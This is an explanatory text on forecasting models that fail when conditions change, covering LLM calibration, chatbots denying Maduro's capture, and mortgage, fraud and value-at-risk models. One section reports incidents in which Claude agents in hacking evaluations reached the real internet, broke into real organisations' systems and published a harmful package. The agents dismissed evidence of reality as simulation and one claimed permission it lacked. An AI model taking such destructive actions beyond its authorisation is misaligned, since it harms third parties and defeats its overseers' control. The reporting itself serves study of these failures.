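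A low ECE does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model in the table got 63 of its 100 answers right, but its overconfidence raised its score to the same 0.25.

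### Calibration on questions about the future

Early findings on familiar kinds of questions were fairly encouraging. A 2022 study found that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning.

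Results for newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

Events after the end of the training data are a better test of new situations, because a model cannot have memorised the outcomes. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, wrote questions about 4,760 scientific advances. When asked which of four approaches would lead to an advance, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time and had an ECE of only 0.033. But when asked whether a particular result would be achieved by a given date, all six models performed at about chance and were overconfident, with ECEs between 0.16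 and 0.31. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time on these questions, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Good calibration on one type of question is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another, even when both concern the same discoveries.

The yes-or-no questions were hard because many of the false ones were altered versions of real results. Given the same evidence, people got 73% of them right and GPT-4o, an older model, got 52.5%. However, the people answered after the events and may have recognised some of them. Novelty alone does not explain the models' errors, because GPT-5.4 did only about one percentage point worse on advances made after its training data ended than on earlier ones.

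Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, also found no sudden drop in performance. They gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web access. On the later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Always stating the overall share of "yes" outcomes, whatever the question, would have scored only slightly worse, at about 0.216. The researchers counted every question settled after June 2025 as new, although one model's training data ran until January 2026. Claude Opus 4.1 is a cleaner case because its data ended in March 2025, and it scored better on the later questions than on the earlier ones. Prominent events were an exception to the overall pattern, since they were no harder to predict than obscure ones before the cutoff but harder after it.

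The largest recent calibration error comes from a model's estimates of its own abilities. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a model's estimates of how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it resolved nine, or 10%. It was overconfident at every level of stated probability, so its expected calibration error (ECE) equals the gap between its average estimate and its success rate, about 0.51. Its estimates were still informative. For a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, there is a 71% chance that the model gave the solved one the higher probability.

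Models are not always overconfident. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), frontier models judging scientific evidence gave probabilities that were systematically too low. Telling them that half of the cases were positive helped somewhat, and further training helped much more.

### How good AI forecasters have become

The best AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. On the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, AI systems estimate the probabilities of events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, and are compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026 the leading systems had about caught up, according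 to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment employs the superforecasters, so it has an interest in disputing this, but its objection in *Not So Fast* has some force. The human forecasts all come from one exercise in 2024, so the institute has to use statistical adjustments to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. As of August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. Parity on those questions is weak evidence of how well AI would forecast a sudden event that nobody has traded on yet. The benchmark also includes questions generated from databases, and Epoch AI lists conflict records and economic series among the sources.

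A model can also be fairly accurate but poorly calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, not far from the 0.15 to 0.20 that superforecasters typically achieve on similar questions. The models were much further from superforecasters on expected calibration error (ECE), which is only about 0.03 to 0.05 for superforecasters.

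Training can narrow the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a fairly small open model to search for evidence and make forecasts, using about 2,100 questions. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of any frontier model in the comparison, and its forecasts were slightly more accurate than theirs.

An easier approach is to leave the model unchanged and correct its probabilities afterwards, for example by lowering every 90% to 75% if past answers at 90% were right 75% of the time. This correction is also a small model fitted to past data. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that several standard corrections made calibration worse on 3,208 later questions from a different forecasting platform. A new method, which learns from the spread of human opinion as well as from outcomes,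 still worked on those questions.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 am Eastern time that day, the technology magazine WIRED asked the free versions of four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini found the news.

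Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces the denials from the other two, ChatGPT and Perplexity. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said Maduro was still in power. It suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media had confused the user. Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise.

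The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, and WIRED called the outdated answers expected behaviour. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When it put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed the automated system that decides when to search. Chatbots do not search for every question because searches cost money and slow the reply. Companies do not disclose how this decision is made. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing power to it.

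One retest cannot rule out other explanations. There was far more news coverage by 5 January, and OpenAI could have adjusted its search settings in the meantime. But the Tow Center is right that the training cutoff did not make the error inevitable, since the other chatbots had cutoffs too.

A failure to search also does not explain the flat denial, since ChatGPT could have replied that it had no information from after September 2024. A plausible reason for the denial is that dramatic claims with no support in the training data are usually false, so a chatbot that rejects them will usually be right. On 3 January the same kind of question had a different correct answer, which makes this an example of concept drift. The incentive to answer rather than abstain would then have led ChatGPT to confidently correct the user instead of expressing reasonable doubt.

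### Agents that mistook the internet for a simulation

The chatbots that denied Maduro's capture had apparently not checked the news. In several security incidents, AI agents had strong evidence for hours and still drew the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests their hacking ability in exercises where an agent has to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the instructions said that the agent had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The agents broke into the systems of real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the cases and treats them mainly as operational failures, in which Claude mistook real targets for part of a simulation. In September 2026, after a longer investigation,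 Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing that the targets were simulated.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new packages, but the model's written reasoning described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

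Anthropic later showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and not addressed the question in 27%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each item was real, while the original model was working on its task. The copies also weren't given the original model's instruction that there was no internet access.

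An unreleased research model provides a fairer comparison. When its target went offline, it reasoned at length about whether its environment was real and ran tests to find out. It labelled 31% of the evidence from that stretch as real, while a fresh copy labelled 66% as real. It found genuine security certificates, yet concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It explained away the date, June 2026, by suggesting that the replica was set in the future. In a later test, a model treated certificates dated 2026 as fakes because it assumed that the year was still 2025. That resembles ChatGPT's mistake about Maduro, except that this model could see the correct date.

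A simple calculation shows how such a belief can survive. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees evidence that is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent pieces of such evidence, it should consider the two possibilities about equally likely. After twenty, the odds should be about 1,000 to 1 that the internet is real. But if the agent assumes that the simulation can imitate anything, it treats every piece of evidence as equally likely either way and stays 99.9% sure.

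Mythos 5's stated belief hardened as the evidence against it accumulated. Anthropic replayed the incident up to many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It rose to about 40% after the software had condensed the model's record of its earlier work for the second time, which suggests the long history was part of the problem.

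Mythos 5's beliefs about whether its target was real do not fully explain what it did. In one set of replays, Anthropic added signs that the environment was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic therefore also describes the behaviour as reckless, a problem of goals as well as of judgement.

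Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when Anthropic then asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

Newer models did better in Anthropic's tests. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, Mythos 5's reasoning averaged about 4, while that of Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. But Anthropic ran these tests in simulated environments, where a model that calls its surroundings fake is correct, so the results may not predict what the newer models would do on the real internet. The research organisation METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

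### An old assumption and new evidence

In these cases, the AI failed in the same way as the credit ratings of the 2000s. An assumption that was reasonable at the start (national house prices do not fall, Maduro is president, the exercise has no internet access) remained after the facts had changed, and the output gave little sign of how much depended on it.

The rating software could only process the numbers people entered, whereas the agents received evidence directly, and copies of the same models could interpret most of it correctly. In this respect, the agents were more like the banks' analysts than the banks' formulas. One bank had given its accurate "meltdown" scenario a probability of 5%. Mythos 5 gave the same figure when Anthropic asked how likely it was that the model's target was real, then lowered its estimate to 2% or less when asked why it was going ahead anyway.

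Language models also give different answers to the same question, which rating software practically never did. ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture one day and confirmed it two days later. Anthropic replayed the research model's deliberation, and in 75% of the replays the model decided that it was in a simulation. Asking a fresh copy of a language model, without the history of the task, can sometimes expose an error, whereas rerunning S&P's program on the same pool of mortgages would have produced the same rating.

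## How changes in behaviour and policy broke credit, fraud and forecasting models

Mortgage models failed before 2008 partly because house prices fell. Lenders had also changed how they chose borrowers, so the same credit score indicated more risk in 2006 than in the late 1990s. This is an example of concept drift. In 2020, lockdowns and government aid caused concept drift in credit, fraud and forecasting models at once.

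### Lenders who stopped checking

Some of what a lender can learn about an applicant is hard information, which an outsider can easily verify, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The rest is soft information, which an outsider can't easily verify, such as a loan officer's suspicion that the applicant will soon lose their job or that the appraiser overvalued the house. Gathering soft information takes staff time, which is worth paying for if the lender will bear the loss on a bad loan. But lenders were increasingly selling their loans to investors through securitization, which turns loans into securities, and investors could base the price only on information they could verify.

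Suppose 100 people with the same credit score apply for a loan. Eighty have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, while the other 20 are about to lose their jobs and have a 50% chance. A lender that phones employers turns down the 20, and 5% of its borrowers default. If it stops phoning, it lends to all 100, and 14% default (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%). The borrowers' credit scores are the same as before, so a model fitted to the earlier loans still predicts 5%.

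Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, looked for this effect in nearly three million securitized subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. Over that period the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Interest rates suggest that lenders stopped using soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in borrowers' rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006. Rates for people with the same score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where a loan officer's judgement should matter most.

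The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to about 268,000 loans from 1997–2000, when securitization was less common, to predict default within two years. The inputs included the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had documented their income and assets. The researchers kept the weights fixed and applied the model to later loans.

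| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

According to the model, loans from 2004 were half as risky as loans from 2001. Average credit scores had risen from 611 to 639, which would have pointed to fewer defaults if a given score had still implied the same risk. For loans from 2006, the model missed more than three-quarters of the defaults, and the true error was probably larger because some of those loans were less than two years old when the data ended.

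Two further tests support the explanation. A model fitted to poorly documented loans from 1997–98 was off by only about one percentage point on similar loans from 1999, when lenders' incentives had hardly changed. The researchers also refitted the model every year, separately for each level of documentation. For 2006 loans, the error was 20 percentage points among borrowers who had given little proof of income or assets, compared with 10 points among those with full documentation, about whom lenders had less left to learn.

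House prices explain part of the error. Rajan and colleagues gave an annually refitted model each state's actual house-price growth over the two years after a loan. Nobody could have known this growth when the loan was made, but including it cut the error for 2006 loans from 15.1 to 6.1 points. It made little difference for loans from 2001–04.

These results fit fairly well with Gerardi and colleagues' finding that recorded loan features explain little of the rise in early defaults, since those features exclude soft information. But researchers cannot observe soft information directly, and securitization grew steadily over the period, so anything else that gradually made borrowers riskier would produce a similar pattern. Rajan and colleagues checked two alternative explanations. If cheaper funding had led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers, interest rates among borrowers with the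 same credit score should have spread out, but they converged. If borrowers had inflated their scores, the scores should have dropped back soon after the loan, mostly among low scorers, but such drops were more common among high scorers.

The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), puts more weight on deliberate selection. Lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even if other facts suggested the borrower was worse.

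### The Lucas critique

Economists had known about this kind of failure for decades. The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas set out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), is the argument that a statistical relationship in economic data reflects the choices people made under the rules of the time. When the rules change, people choose differently, so the old relationship is a poor guide to what the change will do.

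Lucas began with inflation. Prices and wages tend to rise faster when unemployment is low, and some economists had inferred that a government could keep unemployment low permanently by accepting higher inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into their wages and prices, and most or all of the gain in employment disappears.

The link between credit scores and mortgage defaults had depended on lenders' private checks, and securitization removed lenders' reason to make them. Rajan and colleagues concluded that if regulators use a default model to set how much capital a bank must hold, banks will adjust their lending to the rule and the model will become less accurate.

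The critique implies that a relationship may shift, but not by how much. Someone has to notice the new conditions and estimate their effect, and the rating agencies apparently did neither in time. For pools from 2005 and 2006, Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between the errors of their default model and the losses that the AAA tranches could withstand. In November 2007, S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

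### Unemployment without defaults

In the spring of 2020, credit models made the opposite error. US unemployment reached almost 15%, and in earlier recessions job losses had led to missed payments. This time, governments sent money to households and lenders let borrowers pause their payments (called forbearance or a payment holiday).

*Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (2021) uses the credit records of more than 20 million US consumers. Cherry, Jiang and colleagues estimated from local economic conditions and borrowers' credit profiles that the mortgage default rate should have peaked at 6.8%. The actual rate averaged less than 2%, so between 1.5 and 2.5 million expected defaults did not happen. By May 2021, more than 70 million people, with loans worth $2.3 trillion, had entered forbearance and skipped $86 billion of payments.

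Forbearance changed which missed payments were recorded as defaults, as well as people's ability to pay, because a borrower who misses a payment with the lender's agreement has not defaulted. But it did more than postpone the problem, since about 60% of the borrowers who entered forbearance had left it by May 2021.

Government payments and unemployment benefits also helped, so Cherry and colleagues looked for a way to isolate the effect of forbearance. The CARES Act, the US relief law of March 2020, guaranteed forbearance for government-backed mortgages, which must be below a certain size. Borrowers just under the limit resemble those just over it. Forbearance was 1.6 percentage points more common under the limit, and the rate of missing defaults was 0.7 points higher, so forbearance prevented roughly one default for every two borrowers who received it.

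Banks need to predict what they will actually lose, even if the models were right about a world without the aid. According to Risk.net's *Strange new world of Covid economics upends loan-loss models*, the largest banks set aside $252.1 billion for bad loans in the second quarter of 2020 and later revised the figure down. By August, credit teams across the United States were rebuilding their models, as deRitis (2020) reported in *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model*. The next year, economies recovered quickly and the same models predicted losses that banks judged too low, so they raised the estimates by hand, according to *From one extreme to another*.

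Some models of corporate debt overreacted too. In *COVID-19, Credit Risk and Macro Fundamentals*, Dubinova, Lucas and Telg (2021) fitted several models to S&P ratings from August 1995 to December 2019 and tested them on the first eight months of 2020. One model used the growth of US industrial production directly to predict defaults among companies rated below investment grade. In April 2020 production was 16.3% lower than a year earlier, and the model greatly overestimated defaults. Another model treated part of each month's production figure as noise and also used recent downgrades and defaults. It followed the actual default rate much more closely.

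Even the better model forecast poorly a year ahead. Corporate defaults, unlike mortgage defaults, rose in 2020, and in April, June and July they exceeded a level that the model had given them only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding. So a model could overestimate losses if it was given the figures for the economic collapse and underestimate them if it wasn't.

### Honest customers who looked like fraudsters

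A fraud detector compares each purchase with the cardholder's habits, and in March 2020 most people's habits changed. Visa pointed out in a paper on pandemic fraud that many detection tools look for out-of-pattern spending, at a time when nearly all spending was out of pattern. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* reports that Featurespace, a fraud-detection company, had to revise its models because sudden purchases of power tools or gardening supplies, which used to trigger alerts, had become normal.

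Fraud is so rare that a small rise in false alarms has a large effect. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its model catches 80% of the frauds. The model also flags 0.5% of honest payments in normal times, but this rises to 1.5% when customers change their habits.

| | Normal times | After habits change |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 800 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 14,985 |
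| Total alerts | 5,795 | 15,785 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 14% | 5% |
| Share of all payments classified correctly | 99.5% | 98.5% |

The model still classifies about 98.5% of payments correctly, so a manager who watches only overall accuracy might not be concerned. But investigators now have almost three times as many alerts to check. If they have time for only the usual 5,795 and choose them at random, they will find about 294 frauds instead of 800. The bank could reduce the number of alerts by making the model less sensitive, but it would then miss more fraud.

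American Express was about to launch a new fraud model when the lockdowns began. Tech Brew (2021) reports that the team stopped the launch because many of the model's assumptions, drawn from earlier spending, no longer made sense. The model did not cover all 112 million of the company's cards until January 2021.

Central Banking's *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* described banks' detection systems as struggling. But Nuno Sebastião, chief executive of the fraud-detection company Feedzai, said in 2020 that its clients had not needed to change their thresholds and that alert rates had stayed flat. He was promoting his own product, but both accounts could be true, because a system that quickly updates its record of each customer's habits would soon stop flagging their new purchases as unusual.

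### A few extreme months

Forecasters had another problem once their data included the pandemic. Least squares, the standard way to fit a forecasting model, minimises the sum of squared errors, so extreme observations have a very large influence on the fitted model.

Suppose an analyst has 100 quarters of data, half with unemployment one percentage point above its average and half with it one point below. Each extra point of unemployment adds half a point to the default rate, so the estimated slope is 0.5. In the next quarter, unemployment is ten points above average, but government aid keeps defaults at their usual level. When the analyst refits the model to the 101 quarters, the slope falls to 0.25. The new quarter has as much influence on the slope as the other hundred together, because influence grows with the square of the distance from average unemployment, and 10² = 100 × 1². The new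 slope is too low for an ordinary recession and too high for the pandemic quarter.

Dubinova and colleagues found a similar effect when they added the first eight months of 2020 to more than 24 years of data on industrial production. The huge falls in April and May lowered the model's estimate of average growth and raised its estimate of how much growth normally varies. An economist who used those estimates in 2021 would have expected slower growth and treated larger swings as normal.

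Retailers' forecasts went out of date within days. At the end of February 2020, pandemic products took less than a week to fill the ten most popular Amazon search terms in several countries, according to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*. ScienceAlert describes an online retailer whose automated system was ordering stock that no longer matched what people bought. Quick retraining did not fully solve the problem, because shoppers who rushed to buy toilet paper one week wanted puzzles and gym equipment the next. The panic buying also stayed in the sales records, so a model that based each March's forecast on the previous March would have led retailers to order far too much toilet paper in 2021 unless somebody had removed the spike.

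### How many banks had problems

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed banks about machine learning, methods that learn patterns from data. About 35% said the pandemic had made their models perform worse (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021), while 8% reported an improvement (Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi, *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning*, 2021).

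The survey covered 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks operating in the UK, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. 35% of these 26 banks is about nine banks, and 8% is two. The Bank left out the answers from six insurers because six was too few to represent the insurance industry.

The banks reported only whether an effect was positive or negative, and small or large, so the results do not show how wrong the models were or how much money the errors cost. A bank with one faulty marketing model could have given the same answer as a bank whose main credit model had failed. The results also leave out errors in credit models that had yet to appear in August 2020, when many borrowers were still on payment holidays. The Bank thought sudden movements in economic data had probably caused the problems, and Bholat and colleagues note that traditional models needed recalibrating too. None of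 the banks said that machine learning had become less important to them, and half said it had become more important.

### Models that change their own data

People sometimes react to a model's predictions in ways that change the data, a problem that *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats formally. The models of 2020 failed because of changes they did not cause.

Ordinary machine learning looks for the parameters θ that give the smallest average error on data from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use, so it becomes D(θ). The average error of a deployed model, called its performative risk, is

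PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case the model is applied to, ℓ is the size of its error on that case, and E is the average. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases.

A lender that charges more when it predicts more defaults makes its loans harder to repay. Suppose the actual default rate is 4% plus half the predicted rate. A model fitted to data from before the lender used predictions predicts 4%, but 6% of borrowers default. The lender retrains the model to predict 6%, and 7% default. Further retraining moves the prediction towards 8%, where it settles because 4% + 0.5 × 8% = 8%.

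Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, and γ and β describe the shape of the error function. For the lender, using squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so retraining works. If each extra point of predicted default caused 1.2 points of actual default, successive predictions would be 4%, 8.8% and 14.6%, and would keep rising.

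A stable model can still do harm. The lender's final prediction of 8% is perfectly calibrated, so backtesting would reveal no problem, yet half of the defaults happen only because the lender made the prediction.

The mortgage market before 2008 had a similar feedback loop. Investors valued loans by their reported characteristics, so lenders made loans to fit those measures. General-purpose AI has also begun to change its own training data. Language models learned to program partly from public websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to comparison sites within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The comparison sites were similar Russian and Chinese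 ones, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful.

Future models will therefore have fewer public answers to learn from, particularly about software that appeared after programmers switched to chatbots. This does not prove that the models have become worse at programming, because developers can also train them on automatically tested code and, with permission, on conversations with users.

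### When more data helps

Fraud detectors had the most to gain from recent data. If a bank retrains its model every night, the model can learn within days or weeks to stop flagging power drill purchases as suspicious, although it would make more mistakes until then. Mortgage lenders had less to gain because they may wait two years to find out whether new borrowers default.

A longer history would have reduced the distortion from extreme months, but only slowly. With 1,000 ordinary quarters instead of 100, the pandemic quarter would have lowered the slope only from 0.5 to about 0.45, but 1,000 quarters is 250 years. A more practical remedy is to give extreme months less weight. Dubinova and colleagues note that a model does this automatically if it assumes a fat-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, instead of a normal one.

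Refitting the mortgage model every year with newer data reduced its error on 2006 loans from 25.5 to 15.1 percentage points. Rajan and colleagues argue that adding older records would probably make the model less accurate, because it mixes loans from careful lenders with loans from careless ones. A record of which applicants a loan officer had investigated might have been more useful than millions of additional credit scores.

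When a model changes people's behaviour, data from before its launch cannot include their reaction. The lender in the example could learn about that reaction by first charging different rates to a few randomly chosen borrowers.

Earlier data could not have shown how borrowers behave during a lockdown with mass forbearance. Dubinova and colleagues tried to improve their corporate model by adding government subsidies as an input. Fitted to pre-pandemic data, the model predicted too few downgrades and defaults in 2020 because the subsidies were far larger than any in that data. Its predictions improved when they included 2020 data in the fitting, but that data would not have been available in advance.

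An AI agent that had read the CARES Act would still have had to estimate how much the aid would reduce defaults, with no close precedent to learn from. Knowing who qualified would not have been enough, because more than 90% of the borrowers who could have paused their mortgages under the Act never did.

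## How financial firms with similar models failed together

In 2020, lockdowns made models at many banks go wrong at once. Firms can also fail together because they resemble one another. They may make the same error, as investors did before 2008 when they relied on the same agencies' CDO ratings. They may react in the same way, such as by selling when a common type of risk limit requires it. Or they may hold the same positions because similar research led them to the same trades. All three are more likely in a monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones.

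### What ten similar models are worth

Suppose ten banks forecast next year's default rate and an investor averages their forecasts. If the errors are unrelated, some forecasts will be too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels out. Less of it cancels if the models have correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction.

Let each of N errors have variance s (for a model that is right on average, the average squared error), and let r be the average correlation between pairs. The variance of the average error adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, which average rs, and divides the total by N². This simplifies to

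(1 − r)s ÷ N + rs

The first term shrinks as the investor adds models, but the second does not contain N. We can split each model's error into a part that all the models share, such as the error from assuming that house prices will not fall, and a part specific to that model. The specific parts cancel out when the investor averages enough models, but the shared part remains in full because every forecast contains it.

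With ten models and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.07s + 0.3s = 0.37s. N independent models would have a variance of s ÷ N, so the ten models reduce variance only as much as 1 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.7, independent models would. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise that figure above 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

| Average correlation | Worth of 10 models | Worth of 1,000 models |
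|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The formula also applies to answers from several language models. For both, a correlation measured in ordinary times may understate the correlation in a crisis. Ten credit models might give different results for ordinary borrowers while sharing one assumption that matters only in a slump. If their correlation then jumps from 0.3 to 0.8, they are equivalent to 1.2 independent models instead of 2.7.

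Better forecasts would not remove the other dangers. Even if ten firms' models all correctly show that risk has risen, the firms can still do damage by selling the same asset on the same day.

### The value-at-risk loop

Many trading firms set a limit on their value-at-risk (VaR). Suppose a firm holds $100 million of shares whose daily returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation, or volatility, of 1%. Its 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, or about $2.3 million, and suppose this is also its limit. If volatility doubles to 2%, the VaR doubles too, so the firm must sell half of its shares to get back to the limit.

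Now suppose ten firms hold the same shares and have the same limit, and every $100 million of sales adds 0.1 percentage points to the volatility they all measure.

| Stage | Volatility | Most each firm may hold | Total sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 1% | $100 million | None |
| After the shock | 2% | $50 million | $500 million |
| After the first sales | 2.5% | $40 million | $100 million |
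| After the second sales | 2.6% | $38.5 million | $15 million |
| End | 2.62% | $38.2 million | None |

The shock alone required each firm to sell $50 million. The firms' own sales then forced each to sell almost $12 million more. In a market with fewer buyers, where each $100 million of sales added 0.3 points, each firm would end up with only $23 million of shares. The example ignores falling prices, which would reduce the firms' capital and probably their limits.

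Economists call this endogenous risk, meaning risk created by market participants reacting to one another rather than by an outside shock. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) compares it to the wobble of London's Millennium Bridge. When a gust of wind moved the bridge slightly, pedestrians all shifted their stance at once to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further.

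In one mathematical model, firms are indifferent to risk but must obey a value-at-risk (VaR) limit. When the firms have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks, and volatility is lower than news alone would make it. When their capital runs low, they have to sell, and volatility rises far above the level that news alone would cause. Prices of unrelated assets also start to move together, because the same firms are selling all of them. An analyst who measured risk in the calm phase would therefore find low volatility and low correlations, but would not see that both depended on the firms having enough capital.

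Some evidence suggests that large firms behave this way. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, studied the published figures of eight large US banks and securities dealers. In the financial crisis, VaR per dollar of assets rose more than five standard deviations above its earlier level, but VaR relative to the firms' own capital changed much less, because the firms cut their borrowing and their assets. A VaR limit would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that VaR limits caused the sales. Adrian and Shin also show that lenders might impose an equivalent limit by contract, so the loop could continue even if regulators abolished theirs. In November 2026, Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reported that sharp swings in share prices were triggering further selling by funds that trade by systematic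 rules.

Economists disagree about whether value-at-risk (VaR) limits do more harm than good. *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001) found in simulations that widespread use of such limits lowered prices and made slumps deeper and longer. But *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk* (Daníelsson and Zigrand, 2006) found that VaR-based rules can make a systemic crisis less likely because they restrain excessive borrowing, though they also raise volatility. *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* describes circumstances in which a VaR rule softens the effect of changing default rates on banks. The feedback loop is dangerous mainly when many firms are already at their limits.

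### August 2007

The clearest case of firms losing money through shared positions occurred in the second week of August 2007, among quantitative hedge funds, which use statistical models to choose shares. Many were "market-neutral", meaning they bought hundreds of shares that their models rated attractive and sold short an equal value of unattractive ones. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. If the whole market falls, the gains on the short positions should roughly offset the losses on the shares the funds bought.

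Funds do not publish their positions, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple market-neutral strategy that each day buys the previous day's losers and shorts the previous day's winners. The strategy profits when short-term price moves reverse.

As more money went into such trades, they became less profitable. The strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. A fund could keep its returns up by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo measure leverage as the value of all long and short positions divided by the fund's capital, so a fund with $100 million in long positions, $100 million in short positions and $25 million of capital has leverage of 8:1. By 2006, a fund needed leverage of almost 8:1 to match what it would have earned at 2:1 in 1998.

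| August 2007 | S&P 500 share index | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.4% | +0.5% | +2.0% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.6% | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.4% | −2.8% | −11.3% |
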